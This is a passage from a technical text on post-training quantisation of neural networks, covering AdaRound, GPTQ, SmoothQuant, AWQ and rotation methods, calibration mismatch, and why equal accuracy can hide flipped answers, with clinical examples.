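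Rounding can also shift a layer's average output. If ε is the rounding error of the weights, the output for an input x changes by εx, so the average output changes by ε times the average input. Bias correction subtracts this average change from the layer's bias. For example, if the rounding errors of one output's weights add up to 0.01 and each input averages 2, the output is too high by 0.02 on average, so the developer lowers the bias by 0.02.

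MobileNetV2 is prone to such shifts because many of its outputs depend on only nine weights, too few for the errors to cancel reliably. Bias correction alone raised its INT8 accuracy from 0.12% to 52.02%, and the full combination raised it to 71.19%. The same combination raised the INT8 overlap score of a segmentation network for everyday photographs from 41.40 to 72.33, close to its FP32 score of 72.94.

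The developer can estimate the average input from samples or from statistics that the network's normalisation layers stored during training. Either way, the correction fits the average input. If the inputs for one group of patients average 5 instead of 2, the output for that group is too high by 0.05, and the correction removes only 0.02 of this.

### Choosing which way to round

Rounding each weight to the nearest level gives the smallest error for that weight, but not always for the layer's output. In *Up or Down?*, Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020) showed this by quantising the first layer of ResNet18 to 4 bits and comparing nearest rounding with 100 versions rounded up or down at random. Nearest rounding gave an accuracy of 52.29%. Of the random versions, 48 were more accurate, and the best reached 63.06%.

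Rounding each weight to its nearest level does not always minimise the increase in the network's loss, because errors in different weights can cancel. Suppose two weights are both 0.4, the levels are whole numbers, and the inputs they multiply tend to rise and fall together. In a formula from *Up or Down?*, the increase in loss is proportional to e₁² + e₂² + e₁e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the changes to the two weights. Rounding both weights to the nearest level, 0, gives 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.48. Rounding one down to 0 and the other up to 1 gives 0.16 + 0.36 − 0.24 = 0.28.

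A layer with n weights has 2ⁿ combinations of rounding up and down, far too many to try. The team's method, AdaRound, searches for a good one by minimising this error:

average of ‖Wx − Ŵx̂‖² over the calibration set

Here W holds the original weights and Ŵ the quantised ones. The input x comes from the reference model, and x̂ is the same input after all the earlier layers have been through quantisation. The software works through the network one layer at a time:

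1. It rounds every weight down and adds an adjustable fraction of a step, between 0 and 1.
2. It adjusts these fractions by gradient descent, in small moves that reduce the error above.
3. It gradually tightens a penalty on fractions between 0 and 1, so that every weight ends up on the level just below or just above its original value.

With 4-bit weights, ResNet18 scored 23.99% with nearest rounding and 68.60% with AdaRound, compared with 69.68% at FP32. AdaRound used 1,024 unlabelled images and took ten minutes on one graphics card. *Neural Network Quantization with AI Model Efficiency Toolkit (AIMET)* (2022), which describes a software package that includes AdaRound, gives 500 to 2,000 unlabelled samples as typical for vision tasks.

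AdaRound treats each layer separately, so it does not account for how errors in neighbouring layers combine. *BRECQ* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the rounding of a whole block of layers together and compares only the block's final output with the original. It gives more weight to output errors that have a larger effect on the network's loss, the measure of error that training minimises. *BRECQ* reports that its 4-bit versions of ResNet and MobileNetV2 had accuracy comparable to those made with QAT and were produced 240 times faster.

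Errors in one block can also interact with errors in the next, so *Pack-PTQ* (2025) combines blocks into larger groups.

### GPTQ

AdaRound makes thousands of small adjustments per layer, which takes too long for a model with billions of weights. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, minimise nearly the same error with a direct calculation. Each column of a layer's weight matrix holds the weights that all the outputs apply to one input. GPTQ rounds one column at a time and changes the remaining columns to make up for the error:

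1. Run the calibration set through the layer and collect its inputs X. Compute the matrix H = 2XXᵀ, which records how large each input is and which inputs vary together. This is the second-order information, since H describes how the squared error curves as the weights change. Then invert H.
2. Round the first column to the nearest levels.
3. Divide each weight's rounding error by the column's diagonal entry in H⁻¹. Multiply the result by the column's entries for the remaining columns, and subtract it from their weights.
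4. Move to the next column, which now holds adjusted weights, and repeat until no columns remain.

For the two weights of 0.4, if the matrix H has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), its inverse has rows (1.33, −0.67) and (−0.67, 1.33). Rounding the first weight to 0 leaves an error of 0.4. GPTQ then changes the second weight by −(0.4 / 1.33) × (−0.67) = +0.2, so it becomes 0.6 and rounds to 1, which gives the better combination (0, 1) without a search.

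H depends only on the inputs, so all the rows of a layer can share one calculation. An earlier method quantised the weights in each row in that row's own order and was too slow for large models. GPTQ quantised a model of 175 billion weights in about four hours on one graphics card. Its calibration set was 128 passages from random web pages, each 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

The table shows results for OPT, a family of language models from Meta. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

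| Perplexity (lower is better) | 125 million weights | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit reference | 27.65 | 10.86 | 8.34 |
| 4-bit, nearest rounding | 37.28 | 12.10 | 10.54 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 31.12 | 11.39 | 8.37 |
| 3-bit, nearest rounding | about 1,300 | about 5,800 | about 7,300 |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | 53.85 | 14.86 | 8.68 |

GPTQ helps at every size, but the smallest model still loses a lot at 4 bits. The choice of method matters less for image classifiers. In a comparison by Frantar and colleagues, 4-bit versions of ResNet18 scored 69.34% with AdaRound and 69.37% with both BRECQ and GPTQ, while the original model scored 69.76%.

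*The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) explains why GPTQ works. It proves that GPTQ, run from the last column to the first, gives the same result as Babai's nearest plane algorithm, an established way of finding a nearby point on a grid.

### Large activations in language models

GPTQ quantises only the weights, but activations cause a separate problem in transformers, the design behind most language models. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that models with about 6.7 billion weights or more have a few channels with extremely large activations in every layer. A 13-billion-weight model can produce 150,000 of these outliers in a passage of 2,048 tokens, but they occur in no more than seven channels.

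Clipping the outlier channels is not viable, because setting them to zero in tests raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%. Zeroing the same number of random channels raised it by about 0.1%.

LLM.int8() splits each multiplication in two. While the model is running, the software finds every channel with an activation larger than 6 in magnitude and computes its contribution in 16 bits. It computes the rest, more than 99.9% of the values, in 8 bits and adds the two results. Ordinary 8-bit quantisation raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-weight model from 12.45 to 16.48, while LLM.int8() kept it at 12.45. Because the software checks each new input for outliers, this protection doesn't depend on a calibration set. However, switching between formats can make smaller models slower than they are at 16 bits.

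Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, avoid the split by moving scale from activations to weights. They noticed that the outliers, about 100 times larger than most activations, stay in the same channels for every token, so a separate scale for each activation channel would solve the problem. In a simulation with the 66-billion-weight OPT model, separate scales gave an average accuracy of 69.4%, compared with 33.1% for a single scale and 69.5% at 16 bits. But fast integer hardware cannot apply a different scale to each term within a sum.

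SmoothQuant gets a similar effect by dividing the activations of channel j by a number sⱼ in advance and multiplying the matching weights by sⱼ:

sⱼ = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α)

The exponent α controls how much of the scale moves. A value of 0.5 suits most models. Here is an example with two channels:

| | Outlier channel | Ordinary channel |
|---|---|---|
| Largest activation | 100 | 1 |
| Largest weight | 1 | 1 |
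| s, with α = 0.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Largest activation afterwards | 10 | 1 |
| Largest weight afterwards | 10 | 1 |

Suppose the ordinary channel has an activation of 0.30 and a weight of 0.40, so it should contribute 0.12 to the output. Before smoothing, the shared activation step is 100 / 127 = 0.79, so the activation rounds to zero and the channel contributes nothing. Smoothing reduces this step to 0.079, and the activation rounds to 0.315. It also makes the weights coarser by increasing their step from 0.0079 to 0.079, so the weight rounds to 0.394. The contribution is now 0.124, close to the correct value.

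Xiao and colleagues set the values of s using 512 sentences of general text. If a clinical note produces a large activation in a channel whose activations were ordinary in those sentences, s will be too small for that channel, and the clipping or coarse rounding will return.

*AWQ* uses the same rescaling to protect the weights. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) observed that a small share of the weights matters far more than the rest. When they quantised the 6.7-billion-weight OPT model to 3 bits, its perplexity rose from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of channels with the largest activations at 16 bits reduced it to 11.39, while keeping the 1% with the largest weights reduced it only to 22.37.

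Mixing formats within a layer is inconvenient for the hardware, so AWQ multiplies the important weights by s before rounding and divides their activations by s. With a step of 0.1, an important weight of 0.14 rounds to 0.1, an error of 0.04. If s = 2, the weight becomes 0.28 and rounds to 0.3. Halving the activation makes this equivalent to a weight of 0.15, so the error falls to 0.01. On average, doubling a weight halves its error as long as the step stays the same. But a large s can push the scaled weight above the group's previous maximum, which widens the step for the other weights. In the OPT model, perplexity worsened from 11.92 with s = 2 to 12.36 with s = 4. AWQ therefore tries a series of scalings and keeps the one with the smallest output error on the calibration set.

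Rotation methods spread an outlier over many channels. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the activations by a rotation matrix and the weights by its inverse, which leaves the output unchanged. With two channels, a rotation can turn activations of 100 and 1 into (100 + 1)/√2 = 71.4 and (100 − 1)/√2 = 70.0. The maximum falls only modestly in this case, but with 4,096 channels a single outlier of 100 becomes about 1.6 in every channel.

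With QuaRot, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model kept 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks with 4-bit weights and activations. At 6 and 8 bits, there was no loss of accuracy, even with nearest rounding and no calibration data. Not needing calibration data is an advantage for a hospital whose patient data are unlike any available calibration set.

### Mixed precision and 4-bit block formats

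Some layers are more sensitive to quantisation error than others, so mixed precision gives those layers more bits and the rest fewer. The simplest way to measure sensitivity is to quantise one layer at a time and record how much accuracy falls. *Advances in the Neural Network Quantization* describes faster methods. HAWQ estimates each layer's sensitivity from second-order information, and HAQ also accounts for the speed and energy use of a simulated chip. The review criticises most such methods for ignoring the hardware, because a bit allocation that saves memory in theory may not run faster on a given processor.

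The choice of bit width also depends on which patients the developer measures accuracy on. Researchers working with skin images have considered patient groups separately when choosing bit widths.

Newer graphics cards support 4-bit floating-point numbers in small blocks that share a scale. Each number has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, so its magnitude can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. These levels are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. There are two common versions:

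| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per block | 32 | 16 |
| Scale of each block | a power of two, 8 bits | an 8-bit floating-point number |
| Further scale | none | one FP32 scale per tensor |
| Bits per number, with block scales | 4.25 | 4.5 |

Both formats confine the effect of an outlier to its own block, but NVFP4 can fit its scale more closely to the data. If the largest value in a block is 7, MXFP4 can use a scale of 1, which turns 7 into 6, or a scale of 2, which turns it into 6 or 8. NVFP4 can use a scale of 1.125, which turns 7 into 6.75.

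The new formats still need careful rounding. *VisionMX* (2026) applies BRECQ's block reconstruction to image models in MXFP4-type formats.

### Current practice and models without a public reference

Many recent methods build on older ones. *REAL-Q* (2026) uses GPTQ's column-by-column correction as a first pass, then adjusts each block according to its effect on the model's final output. *Towards Green AI* (2026), on the energy use of quantised language models, covers AutoAWQ, a software library that applies AWQ. But these methods don't always transfer to new kinds of model. *C-PTQ* (2026) reports that GPTQ does worse than nearest rounding on the latest models that handle both images and text.

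Some developers now quantise their models themselves before release. OpenAI quantised most of the weights of its open gpt-oss models to MXFP4 during the last stage of training and published only that version. Because this training adapted the models to low precision, the method is closer to QAT than to PTQ.

A hospital that uses such a model has no public higher-precision version to compare it with. Software can convert the 4-bit weights to 16-bit numbers, but this only stores the same rounded values in a larger format. The hospital can still measure the model's accuracy against expert diagnoses, but it cannot find out which answers changed when OpenAI reduced the precision.

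### Inputs unlike the calibration set

AdaRound, BRECQ, GPTQ and AWQ all choose the quantised weights that give the smallest average error over a calibration set. This provides no guarantee for inputs of a different kind, and making errors cancel for typical inputs can make them larger for unusual ones. Suppose the two inputs to the weights of 0.4 are always equal in the calibration set, and then a patient arrives for whom they have opposite signs:

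| Inputs | Exact output | Both weights rounded to 0 | One rounded to 0, the other to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (typical) | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and −1 (unusual) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The calibrated choice, in the last column, reduces the error for typical inputs from 0.8 to 0.2 but increases it from 0 to 1 for the unusual patient.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect of calibrating a 3-bit OPT model on one type of text and testing it on another, using medical abstracts from PubMed and emails from the energy company Enron.

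| Perplexity | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on PubMed, calibrated on PubMed | 32.48 | 32.56 |
| Tested on PubMed, calibrated on Enron | 34.81 | 33.16 |
| Tested on Enron, calibrated on Enron | 45.52 | 44.57 |
| Tested on Enron, calibrated on PubMed | 50.41 | 45.07 |

Calibrating on the wrong text worsened GPTQ's score by 2.3 to 4.9 points and AWQ's by 0.5 to 0.6. AWQ is probably less affected because it takes only the average size of each channel's activations from the calibration set, whereas GPTQ also uses the relationships between channels. GPTQ also did worse than nearest rounding at captioning photographs. The 16-bit model had a caption score of 81.70, compared with 77.13 for 4-bit nearest rounding, 74.98 for GPTQ and 80.53 for AWQ. Both comparisons come from the paper that introduced AWQ, but *C-PTQ* found the same weakness in GPTQ three years later.

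In a more reassuring test, Nagel and colleagues calibrated AdaRound for an ImageNet classifier with images from two other collections that contained only a few of the classifier's 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. But ImageNet and the other two collections all consist of everyday photographs, so we can infer little from the test about a scanner or disease that is missing from the calibration set.

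A smaller average error is likely to mean smaller worst errors too, and this is clearly so when nearest rounding ruins the network. AdaRound raised the accuracy of 4-bit ResNet18 from 24% to 69%, and nearest rounding almost certainly didn't classify rare classes more accurately. The average also limits how common large errors can be. If the mean squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.01, the maximum share of inputs with a squared error above 1 falls from 4% to 1%.

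But this limit applies only to inputs like those in the calibration set, and the remaining 1% could include every patient with a rare finding. The worst possible error can even grow, because AdaRound can move a weight by almost a whole step, while nearest rounding moves a weight within the quantisation range by at most half a step.

A method that reduces quantisation error for most inputs can also do little for rare ones. *DFRot* (2024) examined the few tokens that produce exceptionally large activations in language models, and found that rotations hardly reduced their quantisation error. Two types of rotation differed in overall performance at 4 bits, but keeping these tokens at 16 bits removed the difference.

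*Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) derives limits on GPTQ's error that depend on the structure of the calibration data. It also describes a version of GPTQ that uses random rounding to limit the error of each output separately, which helps a low-bit model identify the most likely next token.

The objection is therefore a good reason to prefer AdaRound or GPTQ over a version that fails for everyone, but a weak reason to skip tests on rare findings. Frantar and colleagues acknowledged that their GPTQ study focused on standard accuracy measures such as perplexity, and called for a thorough study of other effects, especially bias.

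### When developers use QAT instead

Post-training quantisation fails most often at very low precision and in small models. In the OPT family of language models, 3-bit GPTQ increased perplexity by 4% in the largest model but nearly doubled it in the smallest. This matters for medicine because many clinical networks are far smaller than language models.

Li, Ma and Cui (2026) suggest in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* that training leaves the weights in a region where small changes hardly affect the loss, surrounded by steep slopes. In their account, the quantisation levels near the original weights lie within this region at moderate precision. When the step between levels is about as wide as the region, nearest rounding and second-order methods can choose a combination of levels outside it, even if a good combination lies nearby.

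QAT can find the better combination because it works with the loss of the quantised network. The software keeps a full-precision copy of the weights. At each training step it rounds them, calculates the gradient of the rounded network's loss, and uses that gradient to update the full-precision copy. If rounding has moved the weights to a region where the loss is steep, the update moves them back towards the flat region.

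*Advances in the Neural Network Quantization* notes that quantisation-aware training (QAT) often needs a large training dataset and more than 100 hours on a graphics card, whereas AdaRound took ten minutes for ResNet18 and needed no labels. A developer without access to the training data can go back to 8 bits or keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision, but either choice makes the model larger.

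## When accuracy survives and when it collapses

QAT requires extra training and higher precision uses more memory, so plain PTQ is preferable when it is accurate enough. In published tests, 8-bit versions of language models usually score within about a point of their reference models. Results at 4 bits range from no measurable loss to scores near zero.

### What "accuracy is preserved" means

A claim that quantisation preserves accuracy is incomplete without a metric, a test set and a margin of uncertainty. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

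√(p(1 − p) / n)

In *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*, Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam (2026) applied this formula to published scores for quantised language models with 9 to 20 billion weights.

| Test | Questions | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | 0.34–0.39 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1,319 | 0.8–1.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | about 3.9 |

On HumanEval, the quantised versions scored between 3.05 points below and 6.10 points above their reference models. They solved between five fewer and ten more problems, a difference too small to rank the methods. On GSM8K, however, an AWQ version of Qwen3-14B lost 4.17 points, more than three standard errors. On the full MMLU test, all the 8-bit versions stayed within 0.77 points of the reference, while INT4 versions lost 0.43 to 1.43 points.

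Both models answer the same questions, so the uncertainty of the difference depends on how many answers changed. If 30 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and 20 go from wrong to right, the score falls by 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Treating the scores as independent would give a standard error of about 1.8 points if each model is right about 80% of the time. None of the sources that Kadvani and colleagues collected reported how many answers changed.

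Test settings can affect a model's score more than quantisation does. Two publishers tested 4-bit GPTQ versions of Qwen3-14B on GSM8K, and one found a loss of 1.06 points and the other a gain of 3.94. Their scores for the unquantised model differed by 20.77 points. A comparison is therefore only meaningful if the quantised and unquantised models run with the same software and prompts. The calibration set must also be separate from the test set. One publisher calibrated a 4-bit version of Gemma 3 12B on questions from an MMLU subject and then reported the model's score on that same subject.

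### Why small weight errors often do no harm

Let L be the loss and Δw the list of changes that rounding makes to the weights. For small changes, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the change in loss:

ΔL ≈ gᵀΔw + ½ΔwᵀHΔw

The gradient g holds the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian matrix H holds the curvature, or how quickly those slopes change as the weights change.

Training adjusts the weights until the average gradient of the loss is close to zero. *Align, Then Correct* (2026) notes that existing quantisation methods assume this and keep only the second-order term in the Taylor expansion of the loss. The average is over all the training data, so the gradient for a small group of patients may not be close to zero.

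With one weight, a curvature of 2 and a rounding error of 0.01, the second term is ½ × 2 × 0.01² = 0.0001. With many weights, suppose that the rounding errors are independent, average zero and have the variance s²/12 derived earlier. The products of different weights' errors then average out, leaving:

average ΔL ≈ (s² / 24) × (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + Hₙₙ)

The sum in brackets, called the trace of H, measures the total curvature. The expected rise in loss is proportional to the error variance, so it is 289 times larger at 4 bits than at 8. A rise of 0.0001 at 8 bits becomes about 0.03 at 4 bits, which is why 4-bit quantisation can damage a network even when 8-bit quantisation is harmless.

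Errors also partly cancel within each layer. If an output adds up 1,024 products with independent errors of similar size, the typical total error is √1,024 = 32 times a single error, not 1,024 times.

### Where this reasoning fails

The expansion can fail because some directions are much steeper than others. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in random directions. Test scores stayed almost the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Even the smallest step they tried destroyed the models' abilities when taken in the worst direction they found. Rounding errors aren't chosen to follow that direction, but they depend on the weights and the grid, so they aren't fully random either.

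The expansion also fails when the errors are too large. In *Understanding the Difficulty of Low-Precision Post-Training Quantization for LLMs*, Xu, Sharify and colleagues (2024) mapped the loss around the trained weights of a 125-million-weight OPT model. Close to those weights, the loss rose quadratically, as the formula predicts, but farther out it levelled off at a high value. Rounding to the nearest value at 8 and 6 bits kept the weights inside the quadratic region, while 4 bits put them near its edge and 3 and 2 bits put them outside. The researchers used one scale per tensor, so finer scales would probably keep the weights inside the region at lower bit widths.

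Errors cancel less when they are correlated. If all 1,024 errors in the earlier sum push the output the same way, the total is 1,024 times a single error. Errors also build up from layer to layer. In *Quantization Error Propagation*, Arai and Ichikawa (2025) identify this build-up as a key limitation of layer-by-layer methods, especially at low bit widths.

*Interactions Across Blocks in Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that methods such as GPTQ simplify the loss of the whole network into a separate error for each layer. Reducing these layer errors does not guarantee a better network. Xu and colleagues found that GPTQ always reduced them but in some cases produced a higher overall loss than nearest rounding.

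Activation outliers are a separate problem, because Δw covers only the weights. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested models that write out long reasoning before answering. These models store activations from earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them. When the team quantised only this cache to 4 bits, using QuaRot, the average score of a 7-billion-weight model fell from 63.30% to 6.25%, while a 14-billion-weight model from the same family lost less than a point. The smaller model had huge outliers in the biases of the layers that fill the cache. Another method, which quantises the values before adding the bias, kept the smaller model's score at 61.59%.

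### Bit width and spare capacity

*"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models in three sizes. It compares the BF16 originals with FP8 (8-bit floating point) and INT8 versions, which quantise weights and activations, and with INT4 versions, which quantise only weights. The table gives average scores on an older set of tests and a harder set, on which random guessing scores 0.

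| Weights | Tests | BF16 | FP8 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | older | 74.1 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 73.1 |
| 8 billion | harder | 27.6 | 27.9 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| 70 billion | older | 84.4 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| 70 billion | harder | 41.7 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| 405 billion | older | 86.8 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| 405 billion | harder | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 48.2 |

The largest loss was 1.2 points, but these results depended on careful tuning. An earlier study had reported a 10-point loss for the INT8 version of the largest model on the harder tests. Kurtić and colleagues reduced that loss to 0.7 points.

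They also express results as "recovery", the quantised score as a percentage of the original score. This can mislead when the original score is close to what guessing would produce. The 8-billion-weight model scored 3.7 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and its FP8 version scored 5.7. That is a recovery of 154%, but quantisation almost certainly didn't improve the model's knowledge of science.

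*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) also found little change at 8 bits. It compares BF16 and FP8 versions of a new model on 32 tests. The FP8 version did better on 17 and worse on 15, with an average difference of 0.06 points.

Below 4 bits, the number of weights matters much more. Liu and colleagues averaged scores on five tests of mathematics, science and programming for models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1 model. The 3-bit and 4-bit weights were quantised with AWQ. The last column shows results for FlatQuant, which transforms weights and activations to even out their ranges.

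| Weights | BF16 | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights | 4-bit weights, activations and KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | 47.4 | 32.1 | 38.4 |
| 7 billion | 63.3 | 62.2 | 56.5 | 52.9 |
| 14 billion | 71.9 | 69.9 | 66.6 | 67.4 |
| 32 billion | 74.5 | 73.7 | 71.3 | 72.2 |

At 3 bits, the smallest model loses 16.6 points and the largest 3.2. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that the region of stable scores widens as models grow. Size also affects tolerance outside language models. In their study of QAT, Li and colleagues rounded the weights of two image classifiers of the same design to 3 bits. The 20-layer version's accuracy fell from 91.96% to 73.96%, and the 56-layer version's from 93.50% to 86.21%.

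### Granularity

A developer with a little memory to spare can use finer scales throughout the network or keep a few layers at 8 bits. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) compared these options in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, using eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and 22 tasks with 200 questions each. They started with 4-bit weights and one scale per row, then added 0.146 bits per weight.

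Using a separate scale for every 128 weights recovered between 33% and 79% of the accuracy gap between the 4-bit and 8-bit versions. Using the same amount of memory to keep the layers that benefited most at 8 bits recovered between 3% and 55%. For Llama-3-8B, the first method recovered 79% and the second 45%. The comparison favoured the second method, because the researchers chose the layers using the same questions they used to score the result.

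Finer scales also mattered more than the choice of rounding method. They raised the average score by 0.095, where a perfect score is 1, and GPTQ and AWQ added only about 0.02 more.

### Architecture

Compact networks with depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, are prone to losing accuracy even at 8 bits. The accuracy of MobileNetV2, one such network, collapsed at INT8 with one scale per tensor.

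Compact transformers can lose much of their accuracy at lower precision. DeiT-Tiny, an image classifier with 5 million weights, scores 72.14% on ImageNet. When Li and colleagues quantised its main weights to 3 bits, accuracy fell to 37.52% with nearest rounding, 56.78% with GPTQ and 66.60% with QAT. The 56-layer convolutional network lost far less at 3 bits, but the difference may come partly from the task, because its test had only 10 classes and DeiT-Tiny's had 1,000.

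### Length of training

Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate the damage from quantisation to model size and training. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) gives one of this form:

ΔL ≈ C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights and P the number of bits after quantisation. The other letters are positive constants fitted to experiments. More training data increases the damage, a larger model reduces it, and removing each bit multiplies the damage by the same factor. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) finds an exponent of 0.53 for training tokens in the Pythia family, so ten times as much training data makes the damage about 3.4 times as large.

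*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) argues that quantisation error depends more on the learning rate than on the amount of training data. The learning rate controls the size of the adjustments during training, and developers usually reduce it towards the end. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the quantisation error stayed nearly flat for about 10 trillion tokens and rose sharply only when the learning rate fell. The team then trained models with 160 million weights on 10 to 100 billion tokens, keeping the learning rate constant before lowering it. All of them ended with similar quantisation errors despite the different amounts of data.

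They also estimated the trace of H during training. It was stable while the learning rate was constant, then rose abruptly, along with the quantisation error, as the rate fell. This agrees with the expansion, in which the same rounding error raises the loss more where the curvature is higher. The amount of training data is therefore a poor predictor of quantisation error unless the developer also knows how the learning rate changed.

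### Task difficulty and length of reasoning

Harder tasks usually suffer more. Liu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-weight model on three sets of mathematics problems, with weights, activations and KV cache all at 4 bits:

| Test | BF16 | 4 bits | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 91.4 | 90.8 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500, mixed difficulty | 94.6 | 82.8 | 11.8 |
| AIME-120, competition problems | 45.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 |

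The 32-billion-weight model's losses followed the same order, at 0, 1.4 and 4.2 points. But AIME-120 has only 120 problems, so a loss of 4.2 points is five problems, which is within the sampling error.

Quantisation errors are more likely to spoil an answer when the model reasons at length. Suppose quantisation adds a 1 in 100,000 chance per token of a mistake from which the model never recovers. Such a mistake would occur in about 5% of answers over 5,200 tokens of reasoning, and in about 21% over 23,400 tokens.

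*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar increase in length. With 3-bit AWQ, the 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, while its average reasoning grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. The model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it in 139 of its 265 wrong answers, compared with 19 of 72 before quantisation.

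The quantised model's predictions differed most from the original's where the original was uncertain. At those points, the quantised model often chose words such as "wait" or "but", which started another line of reasoning. Making these words less likely shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average across models and tests, and accuracy mostly held steady or improved, so the extra length at least partly caused the errors. With 8-bit quantisation or 4-bit weights, both accuracy and length stayed close to the original.

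### What can be predicted before testing

Fewer bits, coarser scales, a smaller model and a harder task all tend to increase the loss, so a developer can often predict the direction of an effect. The developer can also estimate the trace of H before quantising and use the expansion to predict how much the loss will increase, but only if the errors are small enough for the expansion to hold.

The size of the accuracy loss in a given model is much harder to predict. At 3 bits, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, lost 15.0 points on AIME-120, while the 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model, which learned by imitation, lost 10.0. *Scaling laws for post-training quantized large language models* describes quality after compression as "highly unpredictable" and proposes features of the local loss landscape as predictors.

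Simple measurements are also poor guides to which layers need more precision. Hu and Ramachandran found that neither the size of a layer's rounding error, the spread of its weights nor its importance to the model's answers reliably identified the layers where 8 bits would help most. In Qwen3-8B, restoring three layers to 8 bits recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, although it reduced the total rounding error by only about 7%. They found those layers only by raising each layer to 8 bits in turn and retesting the model.

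## Equal accuracy with different answers

Even when quantisation leaves a model's accuracy unchanged, it usually changes some of the answers. Developers who swap one model for the other often rely on this argument:

1. The reference model has passed clinical validation.
2. The quantised model is as accurate as the reference model.
3. Therefore, the quantised model may replace the reference model.

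*Quantized Machine Learning Models for Medical Imaging in Low-Resource Healthcare Settings* (2026) makes a similar argument about a brain tumour classifier converted to FP16. On 573 images, accuracy rose from 82.20% to 82.37%, a gain of one correct answer. The paper concludes that FP16 keeps the learned decision boundaries "almost exactly". This is probably true, because FP16 changes the weights very little, but the accuracy scores don't show it. They would be the same if one wrong answer had become right, or if 51 wrong answers had become right and 50 right answers had become wrong.

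Accuracy measures how many patients a model gets right, not which ones. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree about 20% of patients if they are wrong about different people. Clinical validation often also covers sensitivity at an operating threshold or results for particular findings. To apply those results to the quantised model, a developer needs to know that it gives each patient nearly the same score as the original model, and equal accuracy does not show this.

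Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, accept that accuracy may be sufficient for evaluating a quantised model if the real task closely resembles the test. But a test can miss a change entirely. Boggust, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Compress and Compare*, describe an object detector whose outputs began to jitter after quantisation. Its developers noticed only when they ran it on a device for a demonstration.

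### Counting flips

A flip is an input on which the quantised model gives a different answer from the reference model. Suppose both models classify 10,000 images:

| | Quantised model right | Quantised model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | 8,850 | 150 | 9,000 |
| Reference model wrong | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,990 | 1,010 | 10,000 |

Accuracy falls from 90.0% to 89.9%, but 290 images change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the task has more than two classes, some of the 860 images that both models get wrong may also have changed from one wrong answer to another.

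Dutta and colleagues introduced the term "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when a language model is compressed. They tested six quantisation schemes on seven tasks and found that accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only a scheme with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations had a negligible number of flips. They did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, and including these would have raised their multiple-choice figures by a further 20% to 40%.

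Gains and losses nearly cancel, even when a model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so those answers change more often. In a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. At these rates, a model with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of them and change 53 of its 400 wrong ones. With four options to choose from, perhaps a third to a half of those 53 would become right, a gain of 18 to 26.

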